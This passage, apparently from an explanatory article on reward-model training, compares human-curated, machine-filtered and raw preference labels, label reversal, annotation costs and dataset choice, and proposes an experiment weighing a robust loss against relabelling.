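An experiment on the first stage separates the effect of cleaning the data from the effect of its volume. The table shows average benchmark scores at the start and after the eighth round.

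| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

With human guidance, reversing rejected labels added four points to the gain from filtering. Reversal also added data, but that can't be the main reason for the improvement, because training on the larger raw set helped little. Without human guidance, reversal made almost no difference, so the automatic filters evidently left in or introduced errors that people could find.

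Human labels alone were not enough either. In a separate comparison with a starting score of 71.0, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines written for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search and AI tools, increased it to 3.2. This fits the arithmetic above, since looking up a fact can correct an error that most hurried annotators make.

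Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. At the stated $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the total cost was about $8,000 to $80,000, which is modest for a company. Another team would probably spend more, because some of the paper's authors annotated without pay. But it might not need millions of pairs, because an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the earlier 70-billion-parameter one after training on about 290,000 curated pairs.

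Choosing a different public dataset can matter as much as cleaning one. The Skywork researchers trained the same kind of reward model on each of about 40 datasets, and average scores ranged from 44.8, for a safety-only part of HH-RLHF, to 69.4. Training on all of them together gave 68.9. Shen and colleagues had earlier found the same on a smaller scale: training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better RewardBench results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

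The evidence for curation is strongest where answers can be right or wrong. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, and the researchers suspect that benchmarks also consist mainly of clear cases. A reward model for tone or humour might gain much less. The improvement does extend to human labels. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 81.2% of a private test set, against 74.3% for GPT-4o.

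None of this shows that curation beats a robust loss on the same labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest. It compares reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, and the versions with altered losses had lower average scores than the company's own earlier model. But the best of those versions trailed by only 0.2 points, and the altered losses were not designed for flipped labels. The robust-loss experiments described earlier don't compare a robust loss with relabelling the data at the same cost.

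A direct test would train four reward models built on the same network, using the ordinary and the robust loss with both the raw labels and a version that people had corrected. If switching to the robust loss on raw labels gave most of the improvement that correcting the labels gave, the corrections would be hard to justify. If it helped only slightly on raw labels and not at all on corrected ones, the money would be better spent on annotators. The corrected set should include pairs that most of the original annotators got wrong, because the two remedies should differ most on those pairs.
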